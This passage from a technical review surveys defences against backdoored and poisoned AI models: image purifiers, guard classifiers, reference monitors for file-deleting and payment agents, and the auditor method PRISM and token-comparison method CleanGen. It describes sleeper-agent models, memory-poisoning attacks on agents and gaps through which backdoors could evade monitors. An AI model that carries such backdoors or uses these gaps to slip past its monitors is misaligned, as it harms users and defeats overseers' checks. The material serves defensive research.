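One external layer can also protect many models. Li and colleagues put the same input filter in front of four kinds of image classifier. On average, attack success fell by 95 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by 3.8. The layer can stay in place when a provider updates the model, whereas a repair or safety test applies only to the version repaired or tested. Providers can also run several versions under one name. Leong found that, under the same test conditions, GPT-4.1 deleted files in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the service and in 1 of 126 on another.

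### Cleaning the input

Input purification relies on triggers being more fragile than the content around them. ZIP (zero-shot image purification), the forerunner of the newer methods, first breaks the trigger with simple changes such as blurring the image or removing its colour, as *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) explains. A diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic pictures in many small steps, then restores the missing detail.

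The restoration can bring back part of the trigger. *BadToken* (2025) applied ZIP to images given to a compromised version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Purification weakened the attack, but enough of the trigger often survived to activate the backdoor, especially when the trigger was a patch.

BDFirewall uses a different treatment for each of three kinds of trigger. The first stage deals with visible patches. Li and colleagues paste random patches onto clean images and train a network to mark the pixels that belong to the original picture. For a new image $x$, the network produces a mask $m$, which is 1 on pixels that look clean and 0 on a suspected patch. A second network $r$ paints over the gap:

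$$x_1=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot r(x,m)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

The second stage removes faint patterns that cover the whole image. Li and colleagues create training examples by mixing a clean picture $c$ with a pattern $\Delta$, as $(1-w)c+w\Delta$, with $w$ between 0.1 and 0.4. They then train a network $g$ to recover the pattern from the mixture, and to output a blank image when there is no pattern. In effect, the network treats the picture as noise and the trigger as the signal. BDFirewall subtracts what the network finds:

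$$x_2=x_1-g(x_1)$$

The third stage targets changes that are almost invisible, such as a slight warping of the image. BDFirewall adds a little random noise $z$,

$$x_3=\sqrt{a}\,x_2+\sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

where a value of $a$ closer to 1 preserves more of the picture. A diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps, compared with 1,000 for ZIP. The order of the stages matters because the noise stage smooths the sharp edges that reveal a patch. When Li and colleagues ran that stage first, attack success for a patch trigger rose from 2.4% to at least 25%.

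The table shows results for one classifier on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Removing a trigger does not guarantee a correct label, so the last column gives the share of triggered images that the classifier labelled correctly after purification.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
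| Small patch | 91.3 | 87.1 | 95.0 | 2.4 | 84.7 |
| Faint cartoon over the image | 93.5 | 88.5 | 99.9 | 4.0 | 74.7 |
| Faint wave pattern | 90.1 | 87.8 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 74.7 |
| Slight warping | 91.2 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 2.8 | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, and Imagenette, which has larger photographs in ten. With the patch attack, clean accuracy fell from 67.2% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 89.6% to 88.0% on Imagenette.

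Each stage works mainly on its own kind of trigger. On CIFAR-10, patch attacks succeeded 93% of the time when the first stage was removed, wave-pattern attacks 99% when the second was removed, and warping attacks 86% when the third was removed. A trigger unlike any of these three might therefore pass through all the stages.

BDFirewall also needs clean images that resemble those in the customer's task. When Li and colleagues trained its networks on CIFAR-100 and used them to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier, clean accuracy fell by a further 5.3 points on average, and attack success for the wave pattern rose from 2.0% to 8.4%. The filter is model-agnostic, but a customer may have to retrain it for each new task.

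*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using networks that other developers have already trained on general images. It passes the image to a tagging model, which produces descriptive words and a numerical summary of finer details. In one example, a trigger made a classifier label a photograph of a church as a dog, but the tagging model still listed "church", "clock" and "tower", and none of its tags referred to a dog. SemPurify then blurs the image to break up the trigger. Finally, a text-to-image diffusion model rebuilds the picture, taking the layout from the blurred version and the content from the tags and numerical summary. The defender has to trust the tagging model, because a compromised one could supply a false description.

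Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify against five attacks on each of three datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. These are the average results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Measure | No defence | ZIP | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 89.4 | 75.7 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| GTSRB | Clean accuracy | 98.1 | 81.3 | 90.8 |
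| GTSRB | Attack success | 99.8 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Imagenette | Clean accuracy | 86.2 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Imagenette | Attack success | 89.9 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

SemPurify also protected CLIP, a model that links images with text. On a dataset of everyday objects, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 0.2%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

Results for the same purifier can differ widely between papers. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after applying ZIP was 0.9% in tests by Yu and colleagues, 81.1% in those by Li and colleagues and 100% in *Lite-BD* (2026). All three figures come from researchers presenting a rival to ZIP. Trigger size may explain part of the difference, since Yu and colleagues used a patch of 2 by 2 pixels and Li and colleagues used one of 3 by 3. *Mask and Restore* (2023) notes that changing the trigger's size can change how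 purifiers compare. The low attack success rates for BDFirewall and SemPurify come from their own developers, so a customer should test both defences on its own images before relying on them.

Purification can also erase details the task needs. Two speed-limit signs may differ by a single digit, which can be as small as a trigger. SemPurify reduced clean accuracy by about 7 points on traffic signs, compared with 3 on CIFAR-10. With a warping trigger, accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.1% to 81.6%. *Mask and Restore* reports a similar problem with faces, where another diffusion-based purifier altered the fine features a recognition system uses. It also reports that stronger blurring disables more triggers but reduces accuracy further.

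Altering less of the image does not solve the problem. *Mask and Restore* introduced BDMAE, a purifier that rebuilds only the regions where it detects a possible trigger. When Yu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy remained high at 88.3%, but attack success averaged 40%. It reached 97% when the trigger was a faint cartoon over the whole image, which leaves no single region to rebuild.

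A trigger that is a natural part of the scene, such as a pair of sunglasses, would be even harder to remove, because purifiers target things that do not belong in the picture. SemPurify's tagging model might list the sunglasses among the things to restore. None of the 11 attacks used to test BDFirewall, or the five used to test SemPurify on classifiers, had such a trigger.

The closest test used the cartoon, which has recognisable content but does not belong in the photograph. On Imagenette, SemPurify left attack success at 6.1% for the cartoon and 1.0% for a patch. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the images using only the tags, attack success for the cartoon fell to 0.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 79.4% to 56.8%. The numerical summary therefore seems to preserve some of the trigger along with the detail the classifier needs.

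### Guard models

Guard models screen text without changing it. Most are language models that developers have fine-tuned to classify messages. An application can send each prompt to the guard first and block it if the guard labels it unsafe. The application can also have the guard check the protected model's response before the user sees it. Checking responses helps when a harmful request looks innocent but the answer does not. Because the guard uses only text, it works with any language model, and developers can update it separately from the model it protects.

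Guards can be effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) describes earlier work in which a guard called WildGuard reduced the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safety training from 80% to 2.4%. Young tested ten publicly available guards, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones.

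With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far smaller than the drop. About 38% of the public prompts were also harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that allowed everything would score worse on the new set. This difference does not explain Qwen3Guard's result, because Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

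The mix of harmful and harmless prompts matters much more for some of the other guards. The score of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the same calculation shows that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, so the drop mostly reflects the smaller share of harmless prompts. Young's finding that guards perform worse on new prompts therefore holds clearly for the highest-scoring guard, but the scores make the problem look more general than it is.

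Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts during training, though the test cannot prove this. The new prompts may have been harder, or less like the guards' training examples. Young also wrote the new prompts to find weaknesses. The test covered only English prompts and single messages, and it excluded commercial moderation services. Two of the guards answered the request instead of labelling it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. An application that uses such a guard has to reject any output that is not a valid label.

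These figures measure how well guards recognise harmful requests, and none of the tests involved a backdoored model. A guard could still help against some backdoors. For example, a guard that checked responses could detect the harmful answers from the model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned, even if the guard's developers didn't know the trigger phrase.

Many other backdoors produce output that looks ordinary. A reply in German, a favourable review and the label "speed limit" are not unsafe. The prompt may look ordinary too if the trigger is a file path or the length of the message. The output is wrong only in relation to the input or what the user wanted, which a guard that classifies content as safe or unsafe does not check. Insecure code is a borderline case, because a guard would have to recognise the vulnerability as well as the subject of the request. Training a guard on more harmful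 messages would not fix this, even if nobody had tampered with the guard.

### Permission checks

When a model can take actions, a developer can limit the damage without judging the text. A reference monitor is a separate program that checks every action the model requests against fixed rules and allows or refuses it, whatever explanation the model gives. Computer security has used this design for decades, and two studies from 2026 apply it to language-model agents.

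Leong built a monitor with two checks for an agent that can delete files. The first controls what enters the agent's memory. Each legitimate record carries an authentication code, which software computes from the record's contents and a secret key. If someone changes the record without the key, the code no longer matches, and the monitor rejects the record. It also rejects records that are too old or have already been used. The second check controls deletions. Before the model runs, the system issues a token that permits deletions in only one folder. The model never sees this token. When the model requests a deletion, the monitor works out which file the request would actually reach and refuses it if the file is outside that folder.

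Leong ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the memory record was forged, altered, reused or missing its code, and the monitor rejected the record every time before the model saw it. In the other trials, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the monitor refused every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the path seemed to stay inside the folder but led outside it through a link, so a simpler check that read only the text of the path would have allowed them.

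Leong presents this as a test of whether the software works correctly, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time unless the program has a bug. Separate testing found a bug that made the monitor accept a record dated ten minutes in the future, because the record's calculated age was negative and so counted as recent. Leong fixed it, but other monitors may have similar bugs.

The monitor did not prevent harmful actions that the rules allowed. In 42 trials, a validly signed memory record contained an instruction to delete files inside the permitted folder, and the agent deleted them in 31 of those trials. The monitor could verify that the record came from an approved source and that the folder was permitted, but not whether the user wanted the files deleted.

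Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, considers agents that save notes in one session and act on them in another. An attacker can plant an instruction on a web page that the agent may later summarise in a note. The note then looks like the agent's own work, so a filter that reads it may find nothing suspicious. Louck's monitor records where each item came from when the agent saves it. A summary of an untrusted page inherits the "untrusted" label, even if its wording looks harmless.

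The monitor uses these labels when the agent requests a payment, a transfer of data or a change of settings. Let $U$ be the set of untrusted memory items that support the important detail of the action, such as the recipient of a payment. Let $C$ be the set of independent trusted sources that confirm this detail. The monitor allows the action if

$$U=\varnothing\quad\text{or}\quad |C|\geq 2\quad\text{or the user approves this exact action.}$$

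Suppose an agent has read a supplier's new bank details on a web page. The monitor will not let the agent pay that account based on the page alone. It allows the payment if the company's own register and the bank both confirm the details, or if the user approves it. Copies of the web page do not count as confirmation.

Louck tested the monitor with eight models from six companies. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 84% of the time when the planted instruction was stored directly and 68% when it had been disguised, for example by a summary. With the monitor, no attacks of either kind succeeded, and the agents completed as many legitimate actions as before. A filter that scored the trustworthiness of each note stopped the direct attacks but none of the disguised ones. Louck also reproduced four attacks that other researchers had published. These succeeded 38% of the time without a defence,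 and the monitor stopped every attempt.

The monitor took 1.3 microseconds per decision because it only looks up labels and applies a rule. A language model acting as a judge took about 2 seconds, roughly 1.5 million times as long. The judge was also less reliable. Louck varied how suspicious a note had to be before the judge blocked it. At the strictest setting, the judge stopped every disguised attack but also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting tested that allowed all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

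The 0% result depends on the labels being correct. The monitor still worked when an attacker took over one trusted source, but 67% of attacks succeeded when an attacker controlled two independent ones. Louck also used a program to check every reachable state of a simplified system with three memory slots and found no way around the rule, but this check again assumes that attackers cannot forge the labels. In a real system, the monitor would also have to trace which stored item the agent used. One of Louck's larger experiments did this by matching text, which an attacker might evade.

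Neither study tested a backdoored model, but Leong's monitor would probably protect against one better than Louck's. Leong's limit on deletions should still hold, because it does not depend on why the model requests an action. Louck's rule checks whether untrusted memory contributed to a request. A backdoored model could supply an attacker's account number from its own weights rather than from a stored note. The set $U$ would then be empty, and the rule as written would allow the payment. A developer could prevent this by requiring a trusted source for every account number, but the system would then need the user's approval more often.

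Even a strict monitor covers only the actions its rules describe. The agents that Hu and colleagues compromised ran a command to download a script from an attacker's server, and a monitor could block that with a list of approved servers. But that monitor would not stop Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper-agent model from saving insecure code in a folder where the model is allowed to write.

If a model only gives answers, there may be no action to refuse. A traffic-sign classifier is supposed to output "speed limit" for some images, so no rule about permitted outputs can reveal that a given image actually shows a stop sign. Louck's monitor deliberately does not handle such cases, and planted notes still often biased the agents' written answers. To catch these errors, a defender needs an auditor that examines the same input and reaches its own conclusion.

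## Using an independent model to check each prediction

PRISM, a method by Xu and colleagues, checks an image classifier's predictions with a separate auditor. The auditor is a frozen vision-language model, meaning a network that learned from images and text together and whose weights PRISM never changes. The classifier predicts a label, and the auditor measures how well the image supports that label compared with the alternatives. If the support is unusually weak, PRISM replaces the label with the auditor's. PRISM needs no training data, labelled examples or access to the classifier's weights.

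General vision-language models often mislabel specialised images such as traffic signs. PRISM therefore cannot reject a label just because the auditor's label differs, and most of the method is for distinguishing suspicious disagreements from ordinary ones.

### Scoring a proposed label

In the main tests, the auditor is CLIP, which converts an image or a sentence into a list of numbers called a vector. An image and a sentence that describes it get similar vectors. PRISM scales every vector to length 1 and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1.

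For each class $k$, PRISM compares the image with a text prototype and an image prototype. The text prototype $t_k$ is the vector of a sentence such as "a photo of a cat", so it exists before any images arrive. The image prototype $c_k$ is the average vector of the images that PRISM has already accepted as members of the class. It captures what the class looks like in this customer's images, which may be small, dark or blurred. If $z(x)$ is the vector of the new image, the auditor's support for class $k$ is

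$$S_k(x)=\lambda\,z(x)\cdot t_k+(1-\lambda)\,z(x)\cdot c_k$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ by default, which gives the two prototypes equal weight. PRISM then compares the support for the classifier's label $\hat{y}$ with the support for its strongest rival:

$$\Delta(x)=\exp\left(S_{\hat{y}}(x)-\max_{k\neq\hat{y}}S_k(x)\right)$$

This margin is above 1 if the auditor also scores $\hat{y}$ highest and below 1 if it scores another label higher. PRISM checks whether the margin is low for class $\hat{y}$, because with a fixed cut-off at 1 the auditor alone would decide the outcome for every image.

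### Setting the threshold

For each class, PRISM tracks the mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the skewness $\gamma$ of the margins. Skewness measures asymmetry and is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low values. A base coefficient $\zeta$, usually −2, sets how far below the mean a margin must fall before PRISM rejects the label. If margins followed a normal distribution, a threshold of $\mu-2\sigma$ would reject about 2.3% of clean images.

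Real margins are lopsided, so PRISM adjusts the threshold with the first term of the Cornish-Fisher expansion, a standard way to estimate the percentiles of a skewed distribution:

$$\tau=\mu+\left[\zeta+\frac{\gamma}{6}\left(\zeta^2-1\right)\right]\sigma$$

Suppose the margins for "speed limit" have a mean of 1.05, a standard deviation of 0.04 and a skewness of −0.6. The correction is $(-0.6/6)\times(4-1)=-0.3$, which changes the coefficient from −2 to −2.3. The threshold is then $1.05-2.3\times0.04=0.958$, compared with 0.970 without the correction.

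Suppose the classifier labels an image "speed limit", but the auditor's support is 0.20 for that label and 0.28 for "stop sign". The margin is $e^{-0.08}=0.923$, so PRISM rejects the label and outputs "stop sign". For another image, support is 0.30 for "speed limit" and 0.25 for the next-best label. The margin is $e^{0.05}=1.051$, so PRISM accepts "speed limit".

The threshold matters most in cases between these two. If the auditor's support is 0.250 for "speed limit" and 0.285 for the best rival, the margin is 0.966 and PRISM still keeps the classifier's label. Margins this low are fairly common for the class, so they are weak evidence of a trigger. With the uncorrected threshold, PRISM would have rejected the label. In this example, it rejects the label only when a rival leads by more than about 0.043.

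### Learning from accepted images

PRISM updates its prototypes and statistics as images arrive. When it accepts $n$ new images as members of class $k$, after $N_k$ earlier ones, the image prototype becomes

$$c_k\leftarrow\text{Normalise}\left(\frac{N_k\,c_k+\sum_{i=1}^{n}z(x_i)}{N_k+n}\right)$$

where normalising restores the vector's length to 1. Every accepted image has the same weight, so a short run of odd images has little effect on a long-established average. PRISM also keeps running totals of the margins, their squares and their cubes, which are enough to compute the mean, standard deviation and skewness. It does not have to store any images.

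Only images whose margin exceeds the threshold are used to update the prototypes. Without this rule, an attacker could make the prototype for "speed limit" resemble a stop sign by sending many stop signs with the trigger. Xu and colleagues tested the rule against attacks aimed at the auditor, including streams of mostly triggered images.

The rule also excludes the lowest margins of clean images, which tends to raise the threshold over time and make PRISM reject more clean images. This may partly explain why PRISM rejected 5.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, rather than the 2.3% a normal distribution would imply.

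The updates also make PRISM less independent of the suspect model than CLIP would be on its own. PRISM adds each accepted image to the prototype of the class that the classifier predicted, so the auditor's prototypes depend partly on the classifier's predictions. This influence is limited because the auditor's own weights stay fixed, and an image can enter a prototype only if the auditor already scored the label as plausible.

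At the start, PRISM has no image prototypes and relies on text alone. It also phases in the skewness correction over roughly the first 100 images, because skewness estimates from a few values are unstable. In the example above, PRISM would apply half the correction after 50 images, which gives a threshold of 0.964.

### Comparison with eight other defences

Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with eight other defences, running all of them without training data. CLP, C&C and LPP repair the classifier. TeCo and SCALE-UP check how stable the classifier's label is when the image changes. ZIP and BDMAE purify the image. Refine transforms the image and changes how the defender interprets the classifier's output labels.

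The test used 11 attacks. Two add a fixed pattern to the image, and four use subtler triggers, such as a slight warping or a pattern that depends on the image. Three are clean-label attacks, which alter only training images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right. The last two, FLIP and GCB, are clean-image attacks, which change only the labels of training images.

The table gives the averages over all 11 attacks, in per cent. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 poisoned 5% of the training data, while those on the GTSRB traffic signs poisoned 1%. The last three rows show PRISM and two simpler ways of using CLIP.

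| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 79.0 |
| CLP | 90.1 | 34.6 | 93.5 | 26.3 |
| C&C | 87.7 | 55.3 | 81.8 | 28.2 |
| LPP | 89.3 | 28.8 | 95.7 | 20.4 |
| SCALE-UP | 83.7 | 37.5 | 97.3 | 46.8 |
| TeCo | 86.3 | 29.5 | 95.2 | 47.8 |
| ZIP | 82.4 | 40.6 | 96.2 | 25.2 |
| BDMAE | 90.2 | 42.8 | 96.8 | 35.8 |
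| Refine | 86.9 | 14.3 | 97.7 | 11.0 |
| CLIP instead of the classifier | 86.7 | 0.4 | 25.1 | 0.1 |
| Average of CLIP and classifier | 94.7 | 75.7 | 91.2 | 28.8 |
| PRISM | 93.2 | 0.8 | 93.4 | 3.6 |

On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced attack success far more than any of the eight other defences. It also raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points, because the auditor corrected some of the classifier's mistakes on clean images. On traffic signs, PRISM again had the lowest attack success, but its clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points, compared with 0.4 for Refine.

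The two clean-image attacks, FLIP and GCB, account for much of PRISM's lead over Refine. On CIFAR-10, Refine left attack success at 30.3% for FLIP and 100% for GCB. Across the other nine attacks, attack success averaged 3.0% with Refine and 0.4% with PRISM. On traffic signs, Refine did better against those nine, with an average of 0.3% compared with 3.1% for PRISM. Refine also preserves more accuracy, so a customer who worried only about those nine attacks would do better with it on traffic signs.

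A team led by PRISM's first author designed GCB, a clean-image attack that completely defeated seven of the eight rival defences on CIFAR-10. Clean-image attacks are a threat and belong in the comparison, but GCB has considerable influence on an average over 11 attacks. The baseline scores also depend on the set-up. ZIP's results differ widely between papers, and in this comparison the attack success rate against it was 9.1% with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10.

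The simpler uses of CLIP show why PRISM needs a rule for choosing between the models. Replacing the classifier with CLIP stops almost every attack, but CLIP is too inaccurate on traffic signs to be useful. Averaging the two models' outputs gives the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but leaves attack success at 75.7%, probably because a compromised classifier assigns such high confidence to its predictions on triggered images that its output outweighs CLIP's.

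A separate comparison suggests that using a second model to classify the images independently matters more than where the defence runs. CGD, an earlier method from the same group, uses CLIP to separate poisoned examples from clean ones in the training data. It reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%, with the same clean accuracy as PRISM. A model owner who has the training data could therefore use a second model before training and get at least as good a result, while a customer without access to that data could get similar protection from PRISM.

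PRISM's results varied little with the design of the classifier. With three other architectures, average attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 2% in each category tested. With CLIP as the auditor, PRISM took 12.5 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor and was at best the second-fastest of the nine defences. Larger auditors that generate text take longer, and one of these, Qwen2.5-VL, did not make the defence stronger. Its average attack success rates were between 1.2% and 2.1% across 17 datasets, compared with 1.3% to 1.5% for CLIP.

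### Why a weak auditor can still help

CLIP identified only 25.1% of the traffic signs correctly from text descriptions, yet PRISM detected 96.3% of the successful attacks on them. PRISM also rejected 6.8% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Detection can work despite CLIP's low accuracy because checking a proposed name is easier than naming a sign. CLIP has to choose among 43 types to name a sign, and many of them differ by a digit or a small symbol. To detect the attack, it only has to find less support than usual for the label "20 km/h limit" when the picture shows, for example, a stop sign.

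The threshold also accounts for the auditor's weaknesses. If CLIP routinely confuses one class with another, clean images of that class have low margins, so PRISM sets a lower threshold for it. PRISM accepts the classifier's label unless the margin is unusually low for that class, which leaves the fine distinctions to the classifier.

This approach should work less well when the auditor has difficulty distinguishing the true label from the false one. To make a model classify a 30 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, an attacker would need to overcome a much smaller difference in the auditor's support for the two labels than if the sign were a stop sign. The average for traffic signs combines easy and hard cases. When Xu and colleagues varied the target label, average attack success ranged from 0.4% to 3.1% across five targets. A customer would still need results for each pair of similar signs to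 know how well PRISM protects them.

The auditor also improves as it processes more signs. Xu and colleagues tested this by removing parts of PRISM in turn. The table shows the averages over the 11 attacks, in per cent, on GTSRB and on CIFAR-100, where CLIP starts out much better at recognising the classes.

| Version of PRISM | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
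|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.4 | 0.2 | 92.3 | 3.4 |
| Without online updates | 70.8 | 5.0 | 87.9 | 23.7 |
| Without image prototypes | 69.8 | 2.1 | 84.3 | 8.5 |
| Without skewness correction | 71.1 | 0.5 | 91.6 | 2.8 |

The updates matter most for security on traffic signs, where attack success rises sevenfold without them. The image prototypes improve accuracy more, because PRISM rejects many correct labels when it uses only the text descriptions.

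Removing the skewness correction made almost no difference in this test, and on traffic signs it slightly reduced attack success. However, Xu and colleagues used the best settings for each version. With the correction, a base coefficient of −2 worked best on every dataset, but without it the best value was about −2 on CIFAR images and −3 on traffic signs. A customer without a set of known attacks cannot tune the coefficient, so a default that works across datasets is useful even if it does not improve the best possible score.

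PRISM raises accuracy the most when the auditor is more accurate than the classifier. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, CLIP was 97.1% accurate and the classifier only 64.8%, and PRISM raised clean accuracy by 26 to 33 points. Such cases pull up the average gain of about 7 points over the 17 datasets. They are a weak argument for PRISM, because a customer with a 97%-accurate model would have little reason to keep the classifier. PRISM is most useful where the classifier is the more accurate model, but there it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. On facial expressions, for example, the classifier was 63.0% accurate and CLIP 41.4%, and PRISM lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

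### Reliability of the results

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper for 2026 after peer review. The GitHub repository *PRISM*, by binyxu, contains the code and scripts for repeating the ablations. No independent team appears to have published a replication yet, and all the figures above come from the method's developers.

The paper also contains inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues write that SCALE-UP failed completely against both clean-image attacks, but their results table gives an attack success rate of 0.1% for FLIP. They write that removing image prototypes lowered accuracy on traffic signs by nearly 20 points, but the averages show a fall of 8. Their two tables for the 17 datasets list different results under several of the same names. One table shows a gain of more than 6 points on handwritten digits for a classifier listed as 99.5% accurate.

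These errors make the figures for particular datasets less reliable, but they do not affect the main comparison, in which the averages agree with the 11 individual results.

Almost all the evidence concerns image classifiers. In one small trial against a single attack, Xu and colleagues adapted PRISM to BLIP, a model that writes captions. The auditor measured how well each caption matched its image, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Caption quality fell only from 62.6 to 61.2 on CIDEr, a score based on similarity to captions written by people. But captions are easy to audit, because a correct caption must match its image, whereas a correct reply from a chatbot may have little in common with the question.

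### Comparing language models token by token

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, apply a second model to ordinary text generation. CleanGen runs a reference model next to the suspect one and compares the probabilities that the two assign to each token. Let $P$ be the probability from the suspect model and $P^{\text{ref}}$ the probability from the reference model, given all the tokens so far. The suspicion score of token $x_t$ is

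$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen deletes the token and uses the reference model to generate another. For example, if the suspect model gives a brand a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.03, the score is 30 and CleanGen replaces the brand. If the reference model gives it 0.30, the score is 3 and the brand stays.

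To save time, CleanGen lets the suspect model write four tokens before the reference model checks all four in one step. If the third is suspicious, CleanGen keeps the first two, replaces the third and discards the fourth. The suspect model then continues from the replacement. On average, generation took 1.30 times as long as without CleanGen, compared with 1.85 times when CleanGen checked every token separately. Checking 20 tokens at a time was even slower, at 1.93 times, because CleanGen discarded more text after each replacement.

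Li and colleagues built the reference model by fine-tuning a public Llama model on 2,000 examples from public datasets. They tested CleanGen on five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with fine-pruning for comparison.

| Behaviour of the backdoor | No defence | Fine-pruning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers the sentiment of a reply | 35 | 12 | 2 |
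| Inserts a line into code | 45 | 9 | 0 |
| Promotes a brand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives harmful answers in a conversation | 65 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives harmful answers to single messages | 77 | 11 | 3 |

Fine-pruning came close to CleanGen in some tests, but it lowered the models' helpfulness scores from between 5 and 6.3 out of 10 to about 4. With CleanGen, no score fell by more than 0.04. When the prompt contained no trigger, the reference model replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens, so nearly all of each reply still came from the more capable model. CleanGen also kept attack success at 5% or less when the reference model had a different backdoor, but Li and colleagues assume that the same attacker has not compromised both models.

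Other researchers have tested CleanGen, with mixed results. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), it reduced attack success to 0% for three backdoors that had worked at least 90% of the time, with little effect on ordinary replies. The test used a clean reference model that had learned the same task. According to the paper, the result does not extend to defenders who lack such a model or cannot see token probabilities.

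*Merge Hijacking* (2025) tested CleanGen on three classification tasks, using a reference model trained on a different task, classifying news articles. CleanGen stopped every attack that produced a fixed piece of text. When the backdoor instead swapped one valid label for another, attack success stayed between 70% and 72%. Ordinary performance also fell from about 85% to below 60% on two of the tasks in the fixed-text test, because the reference model often replaced correct answers with its own.

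The formula helps explain why swapped labels get through. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.05 or less. A line of malicious code in an ordinary program easily meets this condition, but the word "no" in answer to a yes-or-no question often does not, especially if the reference model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. Lowering the cut-off to 5 would allow CleanGen to flag tokens with reference probabilities up to 0.20, but the reference model can give a wrong label a higher probability than that.

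PRISM handles this situation better because it compares the proposed label with the alternatives and with the usual margin for the class. It can do this because a classifier has a short list of labels, and each comes up repeatedly. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens in contexts that rarely repeat, so there is no comparable record of what is normal.

CleanGen also needs more access than PRISM. The defender must see the suspect model's probabilities and be able to make it continue from a replaced token, which many cloud services do not allow. *ConfGuard* (2025) points out that the reference model must be clean and must divide text into the same tokens as the suspect model. A company with its own tokeniser may have no suitable public model.

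Checking individual tokens may also miss backdoors in agents that complete tasks in several steps. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compared the probabilities of malicious and ordinary tokens in such agents. The malicious tokens were slightly more likely on average, but the difference was inconsistent, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did. One suggested reason is that the harm can come several steps after the trigger, with normal reasoning and tool results in between, so by then each token may look reasonable given the text before it. The researchers recommend judging the whole sequence of actions instead.

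Some newer detectors don't need a reference model because they examine the suspect model's own behaviour. *ConfGuard* does this for conventional language models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does it for models that start with a blank answer and fill in the words in stages. Its method, UNMASK, hides words in the prompt and measures how much the model's first prediction of the answer changes. Across 40 poisoned settings, UNMASK detected an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs, compared with 54.8% for the best method adapted from other models, and wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs. These results are strong, but UNMASK shares SCALE-UP's weakness of relying on evidence from the compromised model.

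Another approach also uses a second model but compares the meaning of the answers instead of their exact tokens. RAVEN, a method for text models, checks how much a model's answers vary in meaning and whether they differ in meaning from other models' answers. A model that always praises one company when its peers give mixed opinions would stand out, however it phrased the praise. *VISTA* (2026) extends the idea to models that answer questions about images. It uses several pictures of each concept because a tester cannot replace one name with another, as in a text prompt. It does not assume a fixed trigger or a fixed malicious response. But clean models can also disagree if their developers chose different training data or rules of conduct, so a person would still have to investigate whether an unusual answer came from a backdoor.

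## When the protected model, the auditor or both are compromised

In PRISM's main tests, the auditor is clean and the attacker does not account for it. An attacker who knows about the auditor can try to mislead it with the images it receives, or compromise it before the customer installs it. Xu and colleagues tested both attacks.

### A compromised classifier and a clean auditor

A backdoor in the classifier does not change the auditor's weights, but the auditor still judges the classifier's label, adapts to the same stream of images, and reads the same image that carries the trigger. Control over the label helps an attacker mainly when two classes look alike to the auditor, as similar speed-limit signs do. The shared stream and image give an attacker more opportunities.

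PRISM learns what is normal from the images it accepts, so an attacker can try to make triggered images look normal. Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on streams in which more than 90% of the images carried the trigger, streams that alternated between clean and triggered images, and streams with triggered images from the start. Attack success stayed below 20% in all of them, and clean accuracy fell by less than 5 points. In a separate test with 50 triggered images for every clean one, about 12% of attacks succeeded.

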